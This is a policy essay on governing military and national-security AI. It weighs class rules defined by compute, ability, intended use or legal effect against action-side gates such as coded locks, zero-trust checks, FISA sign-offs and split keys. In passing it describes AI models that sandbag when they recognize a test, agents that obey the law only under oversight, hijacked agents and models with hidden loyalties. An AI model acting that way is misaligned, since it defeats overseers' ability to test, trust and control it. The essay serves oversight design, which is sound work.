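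The Commerce Department didn't publish the order. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for it. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a rule covering goods that may reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. Press reports traced the order to a US company's warning to officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use the models' full hacking skills. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models. The article found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

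If Anthropic was right, a foreign user could have exploited the same weakness in a rival's model. No public report describes a similar order to a rival, though letters of this kind are normally private. On 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request and not under an order. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 ten days earlier. That model was less capable at hacking than the newest closed models, and an American licence requirement on Anthropic did not restrict it.

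Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after a review with Anthropic. He cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a product reaches a user who isn't allowed to have it.

Because the order named specific models, the department could act quickly, without first agreeing on a definition, and Anthropic knew exactly which products it covered. But the department would have had to rewrite the order for each new release. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could go further by identifying the technical parameters that worrying models share, then publishing a control on every model that meets them.

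### Four definitions and five systems

A class rule could define the systems it covers by their training compute, their test performance, their owners' intended use, or the legal effect of their output. The table applies each definition to five systems that might compile the target list. The first is the agency's own gated frontier model, and the last is a pair of weaker models, one that finds people in the records and one that ranks them. The second column shows an order like the June one, assuming it names the agency's model.

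| System | Named model | Training compute | Measured ability | Intended use | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's gated frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes | If declared | Yes |
| Rival vendor's frontier model | No | Yes | Yes | If declared | Yes |
| Open-weight model on a government server | No | Only the largest | If testers know of it | If declared | Yes |
| Small student distilled for this task | No | No | If tested on this task | If declared | Yes |
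| Two weaker models working together | No | No | If tested together | Rarely | Yes |

**Training compute** is the easiest of the four to count. For a language model, a common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens in the training data

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Training a 72-billion-weight student model once through 10,750 examples of 2,000 tokens each takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a millionth of the threshold. The model used in the Shanghai project would stay under the threshold even if its base model's training were counted, because Alibaba reported training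 its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which puts the 72-billion-weight version at about 8 × 10²⁴ operations at most.

A compute threshold can still help a government anticipate a powerful new model. Developers know how much compute a model will use before they finish training it, and they can't lower that figure by making the model underperform on a test. But the threshold is a poor guide to whether an old or small model can do a particular task.

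**Measured ability** is closer to what the rule is meant to control. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the Anthropic order, uses this approach for hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", regardless of who made it. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

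All of this is voluntary. Officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order rules out any mandatory licensing or advance clearance of new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless describes it in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The order defines a class of capability better than the June letter does, but it covers only one capability and only developers who take part. It also has no rule about what a government office may do with a covered model it has obtained.

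An ability test can miss both of the small systems in the table. A student model trained for one task may score poorly on general tests, so testers would have to test it on that task. Testing models one at a time misses the pair. Suppose a system falls in the class if it produces a usable target list in at least half of its attempts, and producing a list takes two steps, finding the right people and ranking them. One model succeeds at finding people 90% of the time and at ranking them 30% of the time, and the other model's rates are reversed. Each alone succeeds 27% of the time, so neither is in the class. If each does the step it is good at, they succeed 81% of the time.

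**Intended use** depends on what the owner declares. A model bought to nominate targets would be in the class from the start, but a general assistant such as those on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal has no particular purpose until somebody types a request. The faction would truthfully describe its student as a tool for matching records. Each model in the pair has an innocent purpose, and only the combination is suspect.

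A **legal effect** test covers a system when its output would lead to something like an arrest, a wiretap or the use of force. European data protection law has a similar test. It generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Including "solely" in an authorization rule would be a mistake, because an official could then take the target list out of the class by glancing at it. A rule that covered any list officials act on would include all five systems, but it would also include a list that a clerk made in a spreadsheet.

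This definition misses lists that never lead to an official act, such as one the faction passes to an armed gang or uses for blackmail. It also covers a great deal of ordinary police work. If an agency used software in 3,000 arrests a month, five approvers would face about 150 requests every working day. The rule would have to be limited to lists above a certain length, or to lists with many journalists, lawyers or political organizers, but officials could then split a long list into short ones.

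The government can use the definitions based on training compute and measured ability to identify which new models to examine, while legal effect is the best basis for deciding which requests need several approvals. The legal-effect definition also requires the least knowledge of the model, so using it comes close to guarding the arrest order or the database directly.

### Rules that already apply whoever the supplier is

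The Pentagon has regulated autonomous weapons as a class since 2012. The current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from January 2023. It covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as those that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and requires designs that let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The same rules apply whether the software came from a large vendor or an open-weight model.

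The directive already contains a kind of multi-party authorization. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three before its use in operations, with two officials taking part both times. This is a three-of-three rule for the whole class, but the officials approve a type of weapon, not each order it receives. They all work in the department whose weapons they review. The directive doesn't cover the target list, since a list isn't a weapon, and it excludes autonomous hacking tools.

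The directive's future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026 the president ordered a new version within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That deadline passed on 3 September, and news coverage since then has not reported a new text. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

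OpenAI's February contract with the Pentagon cites the directive by its 2023 date. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes won't loosen it. If OpenAI is right, the old standard could survive in its contract after the department had dropped it for everyone else. Officials who found the standard inconvenient could then use a vendor whose contract lacked the clause.

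The rule on nuclear weapons is in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which declares it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule covers every supplier and remains in force, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty, inspector or procedure for reporting breaches.

The third rule was the closest to what the target list would require. In October 2024 President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) with a framework for national security agencies. The framework prohibited some uses of any AI system, including tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, and removing humans from critical steps in decisions about using nuclear weapons. The aide's list of opposition organizers would very probably have broken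 the first prohibition. The framework also listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum precautions, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy organization that opposed the change.

NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old text outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum forbids using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) counts these among the clearest civil liberties commitments in American AI policy, but notes that no dedicated body or reporting requirement enforces them. The memorandum also ordered a new governance policy for AI in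 national security systems, with a classified annex, so there may be prohibitions the public can't read.

### What the 2027 defence act might add

The defence act for fiscal year 2027 could put a class rule into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. That version would write the weapons directive's review process into law and define what human judgment requires, including operator supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of how it selected targets. It would also ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" and create a repository of AI failures and near misses. The bill doesn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, though a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Its protections against domestic surveillance are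 less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee lists sections on reporting AI incidents, deploying new models rapidly, and updating the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In late November negotiators were still working on a joint text (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and the war with Iran.

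None of the proposals described here would require several people to approve a request like the aide's. A separate U.S. Senate bill comes closer to defining a class by ability. Its list of "materially concerning model behavior" includes large gains in hacking, evading safeguards, and work related to chemical or biological weapons. The list doesn't name surveillance or repression, although a clause on other significant risks to national security might cover them.

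### Buying only AI that refuses illegal orders

Another approach would set one standard for every AI agent the government uses. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, define AI agents as systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. In a shorter article for Lawfare, a legal publication, they contrast it with an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its superior, has no fear of punishment and breaks the law whenever that helps. Their example, from a dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, is a president who orders Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. Members of the military would have a legal duty to refuse, but an AI henchman would carry out the order.

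As a purchasing standard, this would address the substitution problem, because the aide would meet the same refusal at every approved vendor. If the standard raised the refusal rate for plainly illegal orders from 90% to 99%, the chance that at least one of five independent models would comply with a faction's order would fall from 41% to about 5%. The standard would also apply to an open-weight model that an agency installed officially, but it wouldn't help against a copy that the faction had retrained in private.

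The agent has to recognize that an order is illegal, which is rarely clear from the order itself. Searching public records for organizers' names is usually lawful, even when what the aide plans to do with the names is not. Even the strictest models in Hall's tests helped with routine changes to repressive software.

An agent that defers to the department's lawyers has the same weakness as an "any lawful use" clause. Tech Policy Press' *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage* argues that such a clause constrains little under an administration that it accuses of routinely acting outside the law. One answer is to list a few acts that an agent must refuse unless a court has approved them, such as ranking people for arrest because of their political activity.

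Hernandez Delgado (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025) thinks the legal side of the proposal is workable but doubts that training can make agents keep obeying the law. An agent might appear law-abiding in tests but break the law when oversight weakens. Buyers would therefore have to keep testing agents after purchase, including in situations that don't look like tests.

Current policy could make it risky to sell such an agent to the Pentagon. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A department could argue that a trained refusal prevents use. A vendor could reply that the same memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, so an agent that refuses to carry it out complies with the policy. The September appeals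 ruling, which treated Claude's training as a possible form of manipulation, makes the vendor's argument harder to win.

### Should rules address "AI" at all?

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that nobody should try to regulate "AI" as such, in the military or elsewhere. The word covers facial recognition, logistics software, drone swarms and chatbots, and a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. They think debate should focus on particular types of system and their applications. They also say that one can rarely tell from the system alone whether its use is permissible, because the context matters far more.

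This is a good objection to class rules based on training compute, and to any that treat a supply-planning tool like a targeting tool. It is weaker against a class defined by legal effect, such as "systems that rank people for arrest", which is narrow and specific about what worries the legislator. The paper's examples also count against narrower rules. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines image-recognition models with models that read text, so a rule for one type of model would cover only part of it.

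Even a narrow category needs careful drafting. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning, more than a decade after the Pentagon's directive took effect.

### Could officials make a class rule work?

Measuring ability takes more attempts than testers often make. Suppose the class covers models that succeed at least 50% of the time, and a model's true rate is 60%. In ten attempts, it would score below 50% about one time in six and be wrongly left out of the class. In 100 attempts, that would happen less than 2% of the time. More attempts don't help if the testers use the model badly, or if the model deliberately underperforms because it recognizes a test. A faction with months to refine its prompts may get more out of a model than an evaluator with a week, so the threshold should be well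 below the level that worries the government, although the class will then include more harmless systems.

Thresholds also go out of date, but raising them isn't always right. A threshold for hacking may need to rise as defences improve, but the one for the target list should stay where it is, and more systems will cross it each year until the class includes models that run on a home computer. A rule defined by ability would then cover most of the software in the building, while a rule defined by legal effect would not, because the number of arrests doesn't grow with the number of capable models.

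Pentagon procedures are slow compared with the pace at which frontier models overtake one another. The 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027, and assessments of its major systems by January 2028. At the recent pace, the lead among frontier models will change at least a dozen times between the act's passage and January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues accept that the task is difficult and that Congress sometimes sets unrealistically short deadlines.

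Undeclared systems are a harder problem than slow tests. The same act counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it leaves out systems still in research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. A faction's system would have perhaps five users. Lowering the threshold would cover more systems in offices that report honestly, but no threshold would catch a system that nobody reports.

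Investigators can look for the things such a system needs. The Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted software development, in force since 8 September, let teams use only approved AI services on non-public information. Teams must also record the models and versions they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If the department extended these rules from software to analysis, an auditor could compare the records with server purchases, network traffic and database queries. A small student model on a single workstation would leave few traces in purchases or network traffic, but it would still need personal data, and getting that data might leave a trace in the database queries.

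Emergencies call for a way to act first and get approval afterwards. The weapons directive lets the deputy secretary of defence waive its review for an urgent military need, and the 2026 act requires the department to tell Congress in writing within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the system and the expected duration. Thirty days is too long for the target list, because a faction that needed the list in the last week before an election would be finished before the notice was due. Foreign intelligence law is stricter: the attorney general can approve surveillance in an emergency but must apply to the special court within seven days. An emergency rule for high-consequence commands could go further and require notice to the outside body at the moment of use, so that approvers could stop an operation that was still running.

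The last difficulty is that the executive branch is both customer and regulator. One president wrote the 2024 framework and the next rescinded it in a sentence. The secretary of defence can rewrite the weapons directive, and his deputy can waive it. None of this is improper, and a new administration has to be able to change policy. But it means these rules can't restrain a faction led from the top of the executive branch. NSPM-11 also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, which is normal for such documents.

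### Congress, the courts and inspectors

Congress can do the most, because only a statute binds the next president. It could define high-consequence commands by their legal effect, require several approvals for them on any system, and forbid spending on systems that bypass this requirement. A spending ban applies to the officials who approve purchases, and knowingly violating one can be a crime. Congress could also require at least one approval to come from someone the department can't dismiss.

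The political conditions improved slightly in November, when Democrats won both chambers. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate committee based its AI rules, is in line to chair that committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the new majorities as at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a rule that the president opposed would need Republican votes or a place in a bill he couldn't easily refuse. The defence act is the obvious choice, as Congress overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of it.

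Congress can also use the reports it already receives. The Pentagon must brief it within 30 days of changing the weapons directive. A committee of senior Pentagon officials must report to Congress on advanced AI by 31 January 2027, including on ways to keep decisions in human hands and prevent misuse. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that the committee had met, and they say it lacks its own staff or budget.

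Courts mostly act after the event and need somebody to sue. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada challenged the June order, but Commerce withdrew it 18 days after issuing it, which probably left the court little to decide. A person on a secret target list would find it harder to sue, because they don't know the list exists. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted or was about to intercept their communications. Judges would be more useful if they had to approve uses in advance. If Congress required a court order before any system ranked people for arrest, a judge would see the request before anyone was harmed.

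Inspectors can find out what departments do in practice. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects out of more than 300. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance rather than binding rules. The officials' frankness is encouraging, but the GAO was asking about projects the department had declared, so its report doesn't show that inspectors would find undeclared ones.

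Inspectors general work inside the departments and have better access, but the president can remove them. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025. A class rule would be safer if both kinds of inspector received the approval logs automatically, so that dismissing one wouldn't cut off the other's access.

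## Would it be enough to guard the action instead of the model?

A rule on a whole class of AI systems works only if officials can find those systems, and a faction can hide a small model on its own computers. An action-side gate avoids this problem because it controls access to whatever a command would use, such as a weapon, a database or a payment system. Staff could use any model, but several people would still have to approve before the weapon fired or the database opened.

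One argument for guarding the action is that models refuse requests unevenly. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI models that can operate other software, found that the most expensive model it tested wasn't the safest, and concludes that authorization has to happen outside the model. Another argument is that repression may not need a very good model. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that enable authoritarian use, such as centralized data and gaps in oversight, don't necessarily depend on advanced AI. Controlling access to the data would also stop an official who used a spreadsheet instead of AI.

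*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes this kind of design in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Models would be replaceable parts that produce analysis but can't trigger an action, while the state would own the software that routes requests, logs them and requires human approval. The paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment, and all five threats it lists come from suppliers. Its design would protect a government from a vendor, but the government would then control which actions are allowed.

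### The coded lock on a nuclear weapon

Around 1960, American inspectors in Germany and Turkey found allied aircraft on the runway with nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, who said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, now called permissive action links, for such weapons.

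The lock interrupts the circuits that arm the weapon until somebody enters the right code. Commanders send the code separately from the order to use the weapon, and the order includes its own proof that it is genuine. Some early locks let two people each hold half the code. Later locks disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The lock works the same way whether the person giving the order took advice from a general, a lawyer or an AI model.

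The locks don't protect against a president who orders a launch. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied their history, says they guard against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, who were the original reason for them. The Pentagon manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (DoD, 1996) describes measures to prevent launches "except when directed by competent authority". In the United States that authority is the president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

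The military also resisted the locks for years, partly because a weapon that won't fire when needed is a danger too. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said the unlocking code for missiles in the United States was set to eight zeros for years. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks were in place but their users had made them useless.

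### A check at every database

Computer networks traditionally had one strong barrier at the edge. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, compares this to an airport, where passengers pass security once and then walk around freely. A "zero trust" network has a checkpoint in front of each resource, and no one is trusted just for being inside the network.

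When a person or program asks for a record, an enforcement point in front of the database holds the request. A policy engine decides whether to allow it, based on who is asking, the device, the time and how well the request fits past behaviour. The engine logs its decision, and another component opens or refuses the connection. Access to one database doesn't give access to another. The same check applies to a person, a vendor's model or an open-weight model.

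This isn't yet multi-party authorization. Under the guide, systems grant access for a session, so an approved account might read thousands of records at once unless the policy limits it. The check also establishes identity better than purpose. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) points out that a correctly identified AI agent may still act outside its task after an attacker has hijacked it. The same problem applies to the aide with the target list, who is also correctly identified, so the agency would have to add a sign-off rule for sensitive searches. The guide was also written for civilian, unclassified systems and doesn't bind national security networks.

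*AgentCap* (2026) describes a stricter check for AI agents. A gate with fixed rules examines each action the agent proposes and, if the action passes, issues a short-lived permit. The permit covers one kind of action on one resource, for a declared purpose and a limited number of uses. An agent that delegates work cannot pass on more authority than it has.

### Six requests

Guarding the action works only if the action requires something scarce that someone outside the faction controls. The table applies this test to six requests a faction might make.

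| Request | What a gate could guard | Who controls it | Does it matter which model helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a weapon | The weapon's arming or firing circuit | The armed forces, up to the president | No, unless the model runs inside the weapon |
| Move troops | Authenticated orders, transport and fuel | Commanders and the defence ministry | No for human troops, yes for automated ones |
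| Search a surveillance database | The database | The agency that holds it | Very little |
| Send money | The payment system | The treasury and banks | No |
| Write a plan for suspending an election | Nothing | Nobody | Yes |
| Attack an outside network | The agency's own hacking tools, but not the target | The agency, and the target's owner | Yes |

Most conventional weapons have no coded lock, but engineers could put one on a missile or an armed drone. The lock would control only the weapon's release, so anyone who unlocked a strike would also be approving any mistake the model had made in choosing the target.

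Human soldiers can refuse orders, which acts as an informal gate on moving troops. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that automating the security forces weakens this gate. An army of drones would need a formal gate on the command link to replace it, but that wouldn't stop a drone whose own model had a hidden loyalty and acted without an order.

**A database with a sign-off rule.** Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their exchanges with Americans. The *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* of 2024 requires FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or attorney before searching this data for an American. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, political appointees may not take part in these approvals, and the Justice Department must audit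 the searches within 180 days. Searches involving elected officials, candidates or political organizations need the deputy director's approval. Searching for the opposition organizers on the aide's list might well require that approval, whichever model drafted the search.

IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes press reports about a ruling of 17 March 2026 by the court that supervises this surveillance. According to those reports, analysts could get round the rule by using filtering tools to narrow a broad set of results to one American's messages without the required sign-off, written reasons or records. The court reportedly held that this narrowing is itself a search of that person. The Brennan Center, which wants tighter limits on surveillance, says the NSA and the CIA reportedly use similar tools. The ruling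 is still secret, so outsiders can't check these accounts.

The FBI claimed that 98.9% of its searches for Americans followed the rules. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that searches made with filters could escape both the audits and the annual count. If so, the percentage leaves those searches out. A rule that restricts an action therefore needs careful definitions too, in this case of "search". Defining a search is easier than defining a capability, because an agency can list every tool that reads its own database.

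The rule's future is uncertain. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues until 17 March 2027 under existing court orders. As of late November, Congress had not agreed on a renewal, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

**Money.** Payments are probably the easiest of the six to guard, because banks outside the department handle them. In 2016 thieves used the credentials of Bangladesh's central bank to send 35 payment orders, worth nearly $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Checks there stopped 30 of them, but five, worth $101 million, went through. Guarding public money wouldn't stop a wealthy donor from paying the faction's bills.

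If a faction asks a model for a plan to suspend an election, it can use the text as soon as the model writes it. Forethought's coup report, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), warns that exclusive access to advanced AI could help plotters with political strategy, propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. The choice of model matters a great deal here because the faction wants high-quality advice.

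Some later steps would still face gates. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, where lawmakers voted within hours to lift it. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted, and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. The decree was harder to enforce than to write. But a clever plan might use only steps that the faction can lawfully take, and no gate would stop those.

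An agency can require several approvals before anyone uses its own hacking tools, but it can't add an approval step to a foreign ministry's server or a newspaper's email system. As Rose and colleagues point out, an organization can't impose its internal policies on external actors. That leaves only the target's own defences, which a better hacking model is more likely to get past. A faction that rents servers and runs an open-weight model doesn't need the agency's tools.

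### Will the approvers read what they sign?

A faction could have an AI system prepare a convincing request, with reasons and evidence, and busy approvers might sign it. A large number of requests makes this worse. Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) gives the latest count as 7,413 searches. If five people each spent ten minutes on every search, the work would take about 6,200 hours a year, or roughly three full-time jobs, which a government can afford. But AI agents may search far more often than people do, and a hundredfold increase would need about 300 reviewers.

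The agency would then be tempted to automate the approvals. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) proposes AI agents that score each request and enforce the decision without human intervention. If agencies did this for high-consequence commands, the choice of model would matter again, because a model would decide which commands to allow. Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker might trick such software into granting access.

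Fixed rules could handle routine requests and leave a small number for people to review. Wei and Shu consider the phrase "human in the loop" inadequate. They want reviewers to be able to reject an output without breaking the workflow, see which model and data produced it, and send doubtful cases higher up. Approvers should also see the original records, because a summary may come from the requester's own model. Managers could test whether approvers pay attention by planting abusive requests among real ones and counting how many are approved. Airports test screeners in a similar way by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images.

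### Copies, and data for sale

A checkpoint can't apply rules to data that has already passed it. If the faction copied the location database last year, a new sign-off rule won't affect that copy. The addresses in it would go out of date slowly. Roughly 8% of Americans move in a year, so about nine in ten would still be right. An agency can reduce this risk by requiring more approvals to export thousands of records than to look up one person, but it has to do so before anyone makes the copy.

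Some of the data is also for sale. The Defense Intelligence Agency buys location data, and Senator Ron Wyden said in an April speech that the FBI and the immigration agencies do too, with essentially no oversight (Sen. Wyden's office, 2026). An approval rule on the government's databases would not cover these purchases. Congress could close the gap by requiring a warrant for them, without any rule about AI.

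### What if the faction owns the lock?

The most serious objection is that a department head may control the database, the software that guards it and the approvers' careers. Rose and colleagues point out that an administrator who can edit the access rules can make unapproved changes, and they recommend logging and auditing every change. Logging and auditing help only if the auditor is independent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists people already in political power among those who might take over an automated military.

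With early nuclear locks, the allied air force had the aircraft and the pilot, but the United States kept the code. Similarly, an agency could keep its database while a court or another body outside the department held part of the key.

Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that any k of n people can rebuild it. For example, if the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to rebuild it, the key can be hidden in a straight line that starts at height 7 at position 0 and has a random slope, say 3. The line has a height of 10 at position 1, 13 at position 2 and 16 at position 3, and each person gets one of these points. Any two people can redraw the line and find the 7, but a single point fits a line from any starting height. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. A three-of-five rule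 uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

When the database's key is split among several holders, the agency can't open the database alone, even if its head orders it to. But the agency still runs the computers, so it might keep an unlocked backup or copy records once the key-holders have approved a legitimate search. The key-holders would also need protection from dismissal.

### Many small requests

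The aide could look up the organizers one at a time, with an innocent reason for each. Five colleagues, each allowed 20 lookups a day without approval, could cover 3,000 names in 30 working days. A central question in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, is whether an authorization is still valid as a chain of actions grows.

The remedy is to count lookups across requests. If every lookup beyond an office's 200th in a month needed outside approval, the same list would take 15 months to compile without it. Similarly, American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to stay below that limit is a crime. Counting would sometimes delay honest investigators on large cases, and it would miss a faction that spread its searches over several agencies unless those agencies shared their counts.

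### What still needs a rule on the capability

Hacking is the strongest case for a capability rule, because the target's owner can't rely on the attacker's government to guard the target. Open-weight models are only months behind, so the rule would give defenders some extra time, and testers would have to keep checking whether it still restricted anything.

Automated forces need a gate on their command links too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a group outside government could build such a force from scratch, and gates on existing command links would not cover it. Rules would have to cover who may build these systems and whose models run inside them, and require tests for hidden loyalties before anyone deploys them.

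Advice on seizing power is the hardest case. People can already learn how governments have suspended elections from many available models or any good library, so withholding ordinary advice would achieve little and would hinder historians and election lawyers. A rule makes more sense for a model that plans far better than human experts and is available to only a few people. Restricting it to fewer users would increase the danger Forethought describes if those users were the plotters. It might be safer to give the legislature, the courts and the opposition access to the same model, so they could look for the same legal weaknesses and close them first.
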